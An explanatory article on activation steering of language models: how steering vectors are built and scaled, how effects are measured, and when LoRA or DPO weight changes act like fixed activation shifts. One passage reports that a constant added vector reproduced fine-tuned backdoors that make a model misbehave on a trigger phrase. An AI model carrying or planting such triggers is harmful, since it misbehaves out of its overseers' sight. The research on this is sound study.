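# Steering language models with directions from fine-tuning and preference training, and controlling for response length

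## What a steering vector is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers usually change how a model behaves by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Activation steering changes the model's behaviour without changing the weights. While the model processes a text, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its intermediate results. This can shift its answers towards flattery, for example, or towards giving away more money in a game. Adding one well-chosen vector can often reproduce part of what further training does, so researchers use these vectors both to study what training changed and to get similar behaviour without training. How much of the effect of training a vector reproduces,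 and how much of that reproduced effect is real, depends heavily on how researchers build the vector and measure behaviour.

### Tokens, activations and weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer has two parts: an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Neither part replaces the list it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that a token carries a running total, its *residual stream*, from the first layer to the last. Leaving out some rescaling along the way, layer number $\ell$ does this:

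$$h' = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h' + \text{feedforward}(h')$$

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer $\ell$, written $h^{(\ell)}$. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model patterned on Meta's Llama. Gaperon has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's activation into one score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

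A model's weights stay the same from one text to the next, while its activations depend on the text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape of possible behaviours and the activations to the path a model takes through it. In this comparison, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape and steering pushes the path sideways. Steering can work because each layer adds its output to a running total. A vector added at layer 13 stays in that total through to the output, along with any changes it causes in what later layers compute.

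### Fine-tuning, LoRA and preference training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of texts to imitate, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to make each token of those texts more probable given the tokens before it. If the model starts with weights $\Phi_0$ and ends with $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, then $\Delta\Phi$ is the *weight difference*. It contains as many numbers as the model has weights, which is 175 billion for GPT-3.

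LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes that change much smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn only an addition to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and the two together hold 65,536. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3 the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000, and a rank of one or two could be enough. That so small an addition can do the work of fine-tuning is one reason to suspect that the resulting change in activations might be simple too. (LoRA has a scaling constant that its users also write as alpha. It has nothing to do with steering strength.)

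Preference training uses comparisons in place of texts to imitate. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, together with a label saying which of them a person, or another model, preferred. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict the labels, then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, reaches the same objective without a reward model. It minimises this loss:

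$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
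- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was before preference training.
- $\rho(y)$ is the log ratio of those two probabilities: positive if training has made response $y$ more probable, negative if it has made it less so.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
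- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs in the dataset.

The reward model is unnecessary because the reward can be written in terms of the model's own probabilities. Under the older objective, the best possible model gives each response its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term for that constant. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of preferences, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The constant's term is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves the expression above inside $\sigma$.

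At the first step of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the log ratio for $y_w$ rises relative to the one for $y_l$. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most weight in each update. The loss doesn't depend on why a response won, so if the winners in a dataset are kinder and longer, training can raise both kindness and length.

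The *activation difference* is the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's on the same text. If it is nearly the same for every text, adding one fixed vector to the original model's activations can approximate the effect of the training.

### Building the vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. Activation Addition, the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, runs a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the second set of activations from the first at one layer, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it processes another prompt. A vector from a single pair is noisy because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore average the differences over hundreds of pairs. Each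 pair repeats one multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that does not. They record the activations at that letter. Because the text before it is identical, the subtraction removes most of what is unrelated to the behaviour.

The outcome is a *difference-in-means vector*: the average activation on examples with a behaviour minus the average on examples without it. With $P$ for the first set and $N$ for the second,

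$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

and steering replaces an activation $h$ by

$$h + \alpha v$$

where the number $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour, and $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model as it was. Other authors write $\beta$, $\lambda$, $c$ or $m$ for the same multiplier.

Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and that two examples show generosity and two do not.

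| | Activation |
|---|---|
| Generous example 1 | (3, 2, 1) |
| Generous example 2 | (5, 0, 3) |
| Mean of the generous examples | (4, 1, 2) |
| Selfish example 1 | (0, 3, 1) |
| Selfish example 2 | (4, 1, −1) |
| Mean of the selfish examples | (2, 2, 0) |
| Steering vector $v$ | (2, −1, 2) |

The first pair alone would have given (3, −1, 0) and the second (1, −1, 4). These vectors agree only on the middle number, and their average is (2, −1, 2). If the model's activation on a new prompt is $h = (2, 4, 4)$, steering at $\alpha = 1$ changes it to (4, 3, 6), and steering at $\alpha = 2$ changes it to (6, 2, 8). The later layers then process the altered activation as they would any other.

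Experiments also differ in the layer and token positions at which they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and found the largest effects at and around layer 13. Raj (*How Far Can You Steer?*, 2026) selected layers 11 to 13 for the same model but layers 17 to 19 of 28 for Qwen2.5 7B, so a good layer in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026) add it at every position of the prompt, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) add it only at the last token. Even with the same vector and the same $\alpha$, adding it at 200 positions is a much larger intervention than adding it at one.

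### Why a bare value of alpha means little

The vector in the example has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} = 3$, and the activation it acts on has length 6. At $\alpha = 1$ the intervention is strong, at half the size of the activation. If the model's activations were ten times as large, the same intervention would be only 5 per cent of their size.

Such differences occur in real models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) collects measurements in which the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in several transformers. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the length of the raw vector, as a fraction of the length of the activation, ranges from 0.12 to 0.27 across the Qwen3 family, with no clear relation to model size. With raw vectors, a fixed $\alpha$ and a fixed layer,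 models seemed to become steadily easier to steer as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they scaled the intervention to the activations and chose layer and strength on separate data, no significant trend remained, though their data do not exclude a moderate one. Correcting the choice of layer and strength, or the way of scoring the effect, also removed the trend, so units were not the only cause.

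Authors fix the length of $v$ in different ways. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales every vector to length 1, so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the push. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps whatever length the subtraction produced. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses $\alpha$ as a fraction of the current activation's own length. One and the same intervention in the worked example, the step from (2, 4, 4) to (4, 3, 6), is therefore $\alpha = 3$ by the first convention, $\alpha = 1$ by the second and $\alpha = 0.5$ by the third. Published sweeps run from 0 to 1 in one paper and up to 200 in another, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone which authors pushed harder. Raj's remedy is to report a relative strength next to $\alpha$:

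$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha| \, \lVert v \rVert}{r}$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of the vector as applied, and $r$ is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. If a paper gives neither quantity, its steering strengths can be compared only within that paper.

A steering vector's effect may also come from its size, since any large enough disturbance changes what a model does, whatever its direction. The standard check is a *random-vector control*, which means steering with random vectors of the same length and seeing whether behaviour moves as much. Raj did this at 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, with 20 random vectors for each. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with about 0.001 for the random ones. But equal length does not guarantee equal disturbance, because a model may be far more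 sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore recommends controls that match how much a vector disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts. Raj also ran this stricter comparison, and the controls still barely changed the probability of the intended answer.

### Three kinds of outcome

The *effect size* of a vector is how much a measured behaviour changes when the model is steered. Studies define the behaviour differently, and the choice of definition affects the result more than one might expect.

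The measure that takes the least computation compares the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed answers to a question, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Tan and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other, which equals the difference of their log-probabilities because the softmax total cancels. Raj converts the same comparison into a probability between the two answers, as do Panickssery and colleagues. After this conversion, the same shift can look large or small depending on where the model started. A shift of 2 in the log-probability difference moves an undecided model from 50 to 88 per cent, but moves a model that already favours the answer by 4 only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. Such scores are precise enough to study one question at a time. When Tan and colleagues did so, they found that on several of their 40 datasets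 steering moved the score in the wrong direction for nearly half the questions, which the average did not show.

A *parsed choice* is the concrete decision that a response contains. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let a model play games such as the Dictator Game, in which it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. A second model then extracts the dollar amount from its answer. For a system that acts, this measure comes closest to what one wants to know, but it requires the steered model to stay coherent enough to state a decision.

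With *judged ratings*, another language model scores the response's text. Sun and Zhang use a scale from 0 to 100 for altruism, and Raj uses one from 0 to 4 for sycophancy, refusal or hallucination. Ratings work for open-ended responses, which have no set answer to extract, but tone affects them as readily as substance does. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, steering tripled the altruism rating while raising the amount of money offered by half.

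Ratings of generated text also don't reliably follow the probabilities of fixed answers. Raj took vectors that worked on two-option questions and applied them to free-form generation. The mean sycophancy rating changed as intended, from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. The hallucination rating was 1.86 without steering and rose to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Raj did not check the judge against human raters, so errors by the judge may explain some of the mismatch.

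Length matters most for judged ratings, because the judge scores the whole text and judge models tend to favour longer answers. A vector that only makes a model wordier can therefore appear to make it kinder. Comparing fixed answers involves no generated text, and scoring a parsed choice uses only the decision, so length can't affect either score as directly.

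## Theory: when a change of weights acts like a fixed shift of activations

### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Before anyone compared weight differences with steering vectors, researchers had found that these differences behave like vectors. *Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) called them task vectors. Adding the task vectors of two tasks to the original weights improved the model at both, and subtracting one pushed the model's behaviour the other way. Task vectors also supported analogies. For example, taking the task vector for photographs of tigers, subtracting the one for photographs of lions and adding the one for sketches of lions gives a weight difference that should help with sketches of tigers, even though the training data contained none.

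It isn't obvious why this works, because a neural network is a long chain of non-linear steps, so moving its weights twice as far need not change its output twice as much. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) examines whether the linear part of the network's response explains the result. The experiments use CLIP models, which match images with text, and replace each one by its linear approximation around the original weights. With the same weight differences, the linearised models were much less accurate than the ordinary models after task addition, so the non-linear part contributes too. But the linearised models did better at subtraction.

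*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) extends the finding from weights to activations. If two weight differences are added to a model, its internal features are roughly the sum of the features of two models that receive one each. Changes in what models compute are also more regular than changes in their weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measures how fine-tuning on eight tasks shifts the match between images and prompts in six image-text models. The shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 across different models fine-tuned on the same task, and 0.23 across different tasks for the same model (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

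All this concerns how weight differences combine. A steering vector requires the stronger condition that a single weight difference moves the activations by about the same amount and in the same direction for any text.

### One linear map

Most of a transformer's weights sit in linear maps, which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix and, in some models, add a fixed list called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from one such map. With input $h$, matrix $W$ and bias $c$, its output is

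$$z = W h + c$$

Fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$ and the bias by $\Delta c$. If we apply that change at strength $\alpha$, the output becomes $(W + \alpha\,\Delta W)h + (c + \alpha\,\Delta c)$, which differs from the original output by

$$\Delta z = \alpha\,(\Delta W\, h + \Delta c)$$

A steering vector $v$ added to the same output changes it by $\alpha v$. That is the formula above with $\Delta W = 0$ and $\Delta c = v$, so steering is the same thing as fine-tuning the bias alone. (Xu and colleagues write $b$ for the bias and $m$ for the strength.) The identity is exact. For a map with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the options compare as follows:

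| Intervention | Change in the output | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning matrix and bias | $\alpha(\Delta W h + \Delta c)$ | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA of rank 8 | $\alpha\,BA\,h$ | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | $\alpha v$ | 4,096 |

LoRA in its usual form leaves the bias alone. Everything it adds therefore depends on $h$, and everything a steering vector adds does not. The two have no term in common, so a fixed vector can stand in for LoRA only if $\Delta W h$ happens to come out nearly the same for every input. To see when it does, let $\bar h$ be the average of $h$ over some collection of texts, and split the change in two:

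$$\Delta W\, h = \Delta W\, \bar h + \Delta W\,(h - \bar h)$$

The first part is the same for every text, and it is the fixed vector that minimises the average squared error. The second part averages to zero over the collection, and it is what that vector leaves out. It is small if $\Delta W$ responds mainly to what the activations have in common and hardly at all to what distinguishes one text from another. Its size also depends on the collection, so a vector that replaces a weight change almost perfectly on a set of similar prompts may be a poor replacement on a wider one.

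Xu and colleagues found that average behaviour follows similarly shaped curves as the strength of fine-tuned weights, LoRA and steering vectors varies. The methods could produce these curves while shifting activations differently on individual texts, so the result doesn't establish how much of a weight change's effect a fixed shift loses.

### A weight change of rank one

The smallest LoRA has rank one. Its matrix $B$ is then a single column $b$, its matrix $A$ is a single row $a^\top$, and

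$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top, \qquad \Delta W\, h = (a \cdot h)\, b$$

where $a \cdot h$ is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The shift always lies along $b$, so it has one direction for all inputs (or the exact opposite). Its size is $a \cdot h$, which differs from input to input.

Take $b = (2, -1, 2)$, which is the steering vector from the example above, and $a = (0.2, 0.1, 0.05)$.

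| Input $h$ | $a \cdot h$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 4) | 1.0 | (2, −1, 2) |
| (3, 1, 8) | 1.1 | (2.2, −1.1, 2.2) |
| (−4, 1, −2) | −0.8 | (−1.6, 0.8, −1.6) |

On the first two inputs, the weight change acts almost exactly like a steering vector, and adding $1.05\,b$ reproduces each shift to within about 5 per cent. On the third input, the same vector points the wrong way, and the error is more than twice the size of the correct shift. Averaging over all three inputs gives the best fixed vector, $0.43\,b$, but this is less than half as strong as it should be on the first two inputs and still has the wrong sign on the third.

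For a change of weights to act like a fixed shift, the model's activation differences must point the same way and have similar lengths, not just lie along one line. With a higher rank $r$, the shift is a sum of $r$ terms, $(a_1 \cdot h)\,b_1 + \dots + (a_r \cdot h)\,b_r$, so the differences can also lie along different lines.

A row $a$ that gives nearly zero on ordinary text and a large number on text with a particular trigger would make the change conditional. A fixed vector added to every text can also produce conditional behaviour, because the layers after it are non-linear, so a constant shift in the middle of the network can change the output on some texts and not on others. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines models that, after fine-tuning on scattered observations, act on the consequences of those observations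 in unrelated settings. In many published cases of this kind, LoRA had in effect added a constant steering vector that pushed the model towards a general concept, and vectors trained from scratch had the same effect. Adding a vector to every text was enough even for backdoors, where fine-tuning makes a model misbehave only if a certain phrase appears.

The results for mathematical reasoning are slightly different. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compares steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning with full training by the same method. The vectors gave similar gains for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and larger gains in a few. Where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap completely. The term in $h$ could account for this gap, although LoRA also has many more trainable parameters.

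Both results are limited as evidence about weight differences, because a vector trained to do well on a task may reach the same score as a fine-tuned model by changing the activations differently. Its success shows that a fixed shift can work, but not that fine-tuning moved the activations along that vector.

### Many layers: first-order steering

The affine identity covers one linear map, but fine-tuning usually changes many of them, with non-linear steps in between. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive a steering vector for this case directly from the weights. They begin with $n$ LoRA adapters, one for each behaviour, and add them to the original weights as in task arithmetic, each with its own strength:

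$$W(\alpha) = W_0 + \alpha_1 \Delta W_1 + \dots + \alpha_n \Delta W_n$$

With all strengths at zero, this is the original model. Turning up an adapter moves the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and for small strengths a Taylor expansion describes the movement:

$$h_\ell(x, \alpha) \approx h_\ell(x, 0) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k\, \frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial \alpha_k}(x, 0)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer. The derivative for adapter $k$ is a vector with the same dimension as the activation, and it gives the rate at which the activation starts to change as the adapter is turned on. The derivatives for all the adapters are the columns of the Jacobian matrix.

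This already looks like steering, with one vector per behaviour and a strength in front of each. But the derivative still depends on $x$. Kunda and colleagues remove that dependence by averaging the Jacobian over $M$ prompts:

$$v_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial \alpha_k}(x_m, 0)$$

For a single linear map, the derivative is $\Delta W_k h$ and the average is $\Delta W_k \bar h$, the best fixed vector from before. To combine behaviours, one adds their vectors. Computing $v_k$ requires an adapter already fine-tuned for the behaviour, whereas a difference-in-means vector comes from comparing texts with and without the behaviour.

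The method makes two approximations, and each has its own error. The first comes from treating a curved response as a straight line. If $r(\alpha)$ is what the Taylor expansion leaves out, then

$$\lVert r(\alpha) \rVert \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sup \lVert H_\alpha h_{\ell,i} \rVert$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation, $H_\alpha h_{\ell,i}$ is the Hessian of entry $i$ (the table of its second derivatives with respect to the strengths), and the supremum is the largest value between zero and $\alpha$. This bound grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples it.

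The other error comes from using one average for all prompts. Let $L$ be the largest distance between any two inputs in the collection, and let $Q$ bound how fast the Jacobian changes with the input. The average squared distance between a prompt's own Jacobian and the mean is then at most $L^2 Q^2 / 2$. In the rank-one example, the response to $\alpha$ is exactly linear, so the first error is zero. There $Q$ is the size of $\Delta W$, about 0.69, and $L$ is about 12.2, which gives a bound of 35. The actual average squared error over the three inputs is 6.9, so the bound is loose. It also limits only the error in the activations, not in the resulting behaviour.

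Second derivatives control both errors, so Kunda and colleagues also devised HeRD-Merging, a way of combining adapters that penalises these derivatives. It adds correction matrices that take effect only when two or more behaviours are on at once. These corrections vanish in the plain Taylor expansion at zero, so for this variant Kunda and colleagues linearise the response to the weights and keep the full dependence of the weights on the strengths.

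The tests used three easily recognised styles: overcomplicated analogies, bullet points regardless of the question, and exaggerated archaic language. Kunda and colleagues used three models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters and trained a rank-8 adapter in each model for each style, on about 10,000 conversations rewritten by GPT-5.5. For each method, they generated 100 responses for each of the eight combinations of styles, from none to all three. They then identified the styles in each response using classifiers that were almost perfectly accurate on held-out text.

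With vectors added at one layer, the desired style appeared in 42.6 per cent of cases on average, or 46.4 per cent with HeRD-Merging. The best competing method reached 30.3 per cent, and the contrastive vectors of Panickssery and colleagues 27.4 per cent. Most of the lead comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the HeRD variant beat the best competitor by 39.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 on Mistral 7B and 0.7 on Gemma 4 E2B. Each style's score is an average over the four combinations that include it (alone, in two pairs and with both others), so the results do not separate how well a vector works alone from how well it combines. The advantage of HeRD-Merging does not prove that lower curvature helps, because the correction matrices also learn directly how behaviours should combine.

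Comparing the vectors with the weight changes they approximate tells us more about the theory. Kunda and colleagues also computed vectors at all layers from the same adapters they merged into the weights. The table gives the percentage of responses with the desired style, using ordinary task arithmetic in both cases.

| Model | Intervention | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
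|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Merged weights | 82.8 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| | Vectors at all layers | 69.8 | 89.2 | 70.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Merged weights | 77.5 | 91.2 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| | Vectors at all layers | 0.3 | 64.1 | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Merged weights | 62.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| | Vectors at all layers | 0.3 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 33.7 |

On Qwen, fixed vectors preserve most of the weight change's effect. On the other two models they preserve about half of it on average, and analogies disappear. The part of the weight change that depends on the text plausibly matters more for analogies, because an analogy has to fit the question, whereas a bullet point is much the same in any answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because analogies survived on Qwen, and on Mistral, vectors at a single layer, from separately trained adapters, had produced them in 17.1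 per cent of cases. Each layer's vector is also an approximation around the unsteered model, and errors from earlier layers may take later ones outside the range where the approximation is good.

### Where in a layer to add the vector

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, approach the same problem from the fine-tuned model. They define an "oracle", an update to the activation that reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly:

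$$\delta h_{\text{oracle}} = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

The oracle is the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Adding the right difference for each text at each layer would make the original model behave just like the fine-tuned one. Computing the oracle requires the fine-tuned model, so it isn't a practical method, but it provides a target. Researchers can study which kinds of update, at which point in a layer, come close to it.

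There are three places to consider. In the layer equations given earlier, $h'$ is the activation after attention, and the feed-forward part computes an update from it. Adding a vector $v$ changes the layer's output as follows:

| Place | Output of the layer |
|---|---|
| Before the feed-forward part | $h' + \text{feedforward}(h' + v)$ |
| After the feed-forward part | $h' + \big(\text{feedforward}(h') + v\big)$ |
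| After the whole layer | $\big(h' + \text{feedforward}(h')\big) + v$ |

In the first row, the vector goes only into the feed-forward part, not into the running total. To see what this position misses, Adila and colleagues expand the feed-forward part to first order. In most current models it has three matrices:

$$\text{feedforward}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h$$

where $\phi$ is a non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. A small change $\Delta h$ in the input and a small change in the weights affect the output in nearly the same way. Wherever the first has $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$, the second has $\Delta W_g h$ and $\Delta W_u h$. The weight change also has an extra term, $\Delta W_d\, m$, because fine-tuning can alter the last matrix. Steering before the feed-forward part has to send everything through the old $W_d$ and so has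 no such term. Steering afterwards can supply it. Even the matching terms agree only if one $\Delta h$ satisfies both equations for the text at hand, which is a lot to ask of a fixed vector.

Adila and colleagues recommend adding the update after the whole layer, because the feed-forward output accounts for only 40 to 70 per cent of the size of the layer's output in the Llama 3.2 model they measured. The rest comes from attention and from what the running total already contained. For a fixed vector, however, the last two rows of the table give the same result, because they add the same terms in a different grouping. The choice between those positions matters only if the update depends on the activation, since the position then determines which values it can depend on.

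Their main method is an update of this kind: $\delta h = W_2 W_1 h$, with two thin matrices at every layer. It came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six tests of reading, common sense and mathematics. That says little about fixed vectors, because the update contains exactly the term in $h$ that they lack. But the same experiments also include one trained vector per layer, and the rank-one update $(a \cdot h)\,b$ from the worked example. This is how far each fell short of full fine-tuning, in percentage points of average accuracy:

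| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-one update |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Letting the size of the shift depend on the text helped on three of the four models, most of all on Gemma. Results vary more between tasks than these averages suggest. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed vectors matched full fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On Qwen3 4B, they fell 11.8 points short on ListOps, where the model must evaluate long nested expressions. The rank-one update fell 13.5 points short there, and the larger update, with thin matrices of rank 8, only 3.1. Because the baseline is the fully fine-tuned model rather than the untrained one, we can't calculate from these figures how much of the benefit of fine-tuning a fixed vector captures.

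Adila and colleagues describe their link between weights and activations as local and first-order, and warn that it may not hold for large changes. They also steered at every layer, so their accuracy results don't separate the benefit of a good position from the benefit of steering at every layer.

### Does DPO push activations in one direction?

The argument so far does not depend on how the weights were changed. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) derive a more specific argument for preference training from the DPO loss. They conclude that DPO acts mainly by adding a steering vector, and that it teaches models to behave as if they had the preferred values without changing what the models believe.

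The argument begins at the end of the network. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, the activation from which the model computes its logits. The last matrix contains one list of numbers $e_y$ for each token $y$, its output embedding, and the token's logit is the dot product $h \cdot e_y$. By the softmax formula,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = h \cdot e_y - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Suppose that the preferred response is the single token $w$ and the rejected response the single token $l$. Both follow the same prompt, so $h$ and $Z(x)$ are the same for both, and $Z(x)$ cancels:

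$$\log \pi(w \mid x) - \log \pi(l \mid x) = h \cdot (e_w - e_l)$$

The DPO loss depends on the trained model only through this difference. Writing $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the frozen reference model, we get the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial h} = -\beta\, \sigma\!\big(-\beta\,[\,h \cdot (e_w - e_l) - g_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)\,(e_w - e_l)$$

The factor in front of the last bracket is negative, so the loss falls fastest when $h$ moves along $e_w - e_l$. The prompt affects the size of the gradient but not its direction. At the start of training the argument of $\sigma$ is zero, so the size of the gradient is $\beta/2$ times the length of $e_w - e_l$.

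The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish that DPO shifts the hidden states for all prompts in approximately the same direction, as Raina and colleagues infer. That would require the same two tokens in every comparison, and a preference dataset contains thousands of different pairs. Suppose that the preferred token is A and the rejected one B after one prompt, B and C after a second, and C and A after a third. The directions are $e_A - e_B$, $e_B - e_C$ and $e_C - e_A$, which add up to zero, so the three examples have no direction in common.

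Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, make this objection in general form. The identity by itself, they note, gives no shared direction once the two tokens differ from one example to the next. They also point out that real responses have more than one token. Take the responses "I would share half" and "I would keep everything". The identity holds exactly where they first diverge, at "share" and "keep", because the model has seen the same text up to that point. From the next token on, it is processing two different texts. The hidden states differ, the values of $Z$ no longer cancel, and each later token adds a term of its own to the loss. For such a token $y$ the gradient of its log-probability is

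$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial h} = e_y - \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\, e_{y'}$$

which is the token's own embedding minus the average embedding the model was expecting. This direction depends on the text as well as on the token. In a response of 200 tokens, the position with the neat identity is one among 200.

A further gap lies between the gradient and what training does. DPO doesn't move hidden states directly. It changes weights, and the weights are shared by all texts. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h(x)$ with respect to the weights, then one step of plain gradient descent with step size $\epsilon$ moves the hidden state for a prompt $x$ by about

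$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\epsilon\, J(x) \sum_i J(x_i)^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial h(x_i)}$$

where $i$ runs over the hidden states that enter the loss. The matrices $J$ can turn and stretch each push before it reaches $h(x)$. So even if every comparison in the dataset involved the same two tokens, the hidden states need not move exactly along $e_w - e_l$. And the argument is about the last layer, while experimenters usually steer somewhere in the middle, where a common direction at the end of the network need not correspond to a common direction.

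Raina and colleagues allow for some of this. They note that the combined update lies in the span of the pair directions, and that it has low rank if those directions cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They also let the size of the shift depend on the prompt, writing it as $\alpha(x)\,v$, which is the rank-one case again. Whether the directions cluster depends on the dataset and the model, and cannot be derived from the DPO loss. Their main support for a common direction is therefore the empirical finding that the activation differences after DPO were nearly parallel.

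Jafari and colleagues built their own method on the opposite assumption. MetaSteer uses DPO to train low-rank changes to the attention matrices, an intervention they also tried in economic games. Attention decides how much each token draws on each earlier one by comparing a query from the first with a key from the second. If training changes the matrices that produce queries and keys, the score for tokens $i$ and $j$ changes by

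$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; z_i\, M\, z_j^\top$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two tokens' normalised activations, written as rows, and $M$ is a matrix fixed by the original weights and the adapters. The change depends on both tokens at once, and it then passes through a softmax. Here a fixed change of weights alters which parts of the text the model draws on, and no single vector can reproduce that for all texts.

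A fixed shift may still come close for some behaviours. For 150 concepts and six models, Jafari and colleagues compared the average shift that MetaSteer produced with the contrastive vector for the same concept. The two agreed better for concepts that affect the whole response, such as its language or output format, than for how a discourse develops or an argument is framed. This fits the contrast that Kunda and colleagues found between bullet points and analogies. Where agreement is low, some other fixed vector might still do better than the contrastive one.

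## Comparing models before and after training

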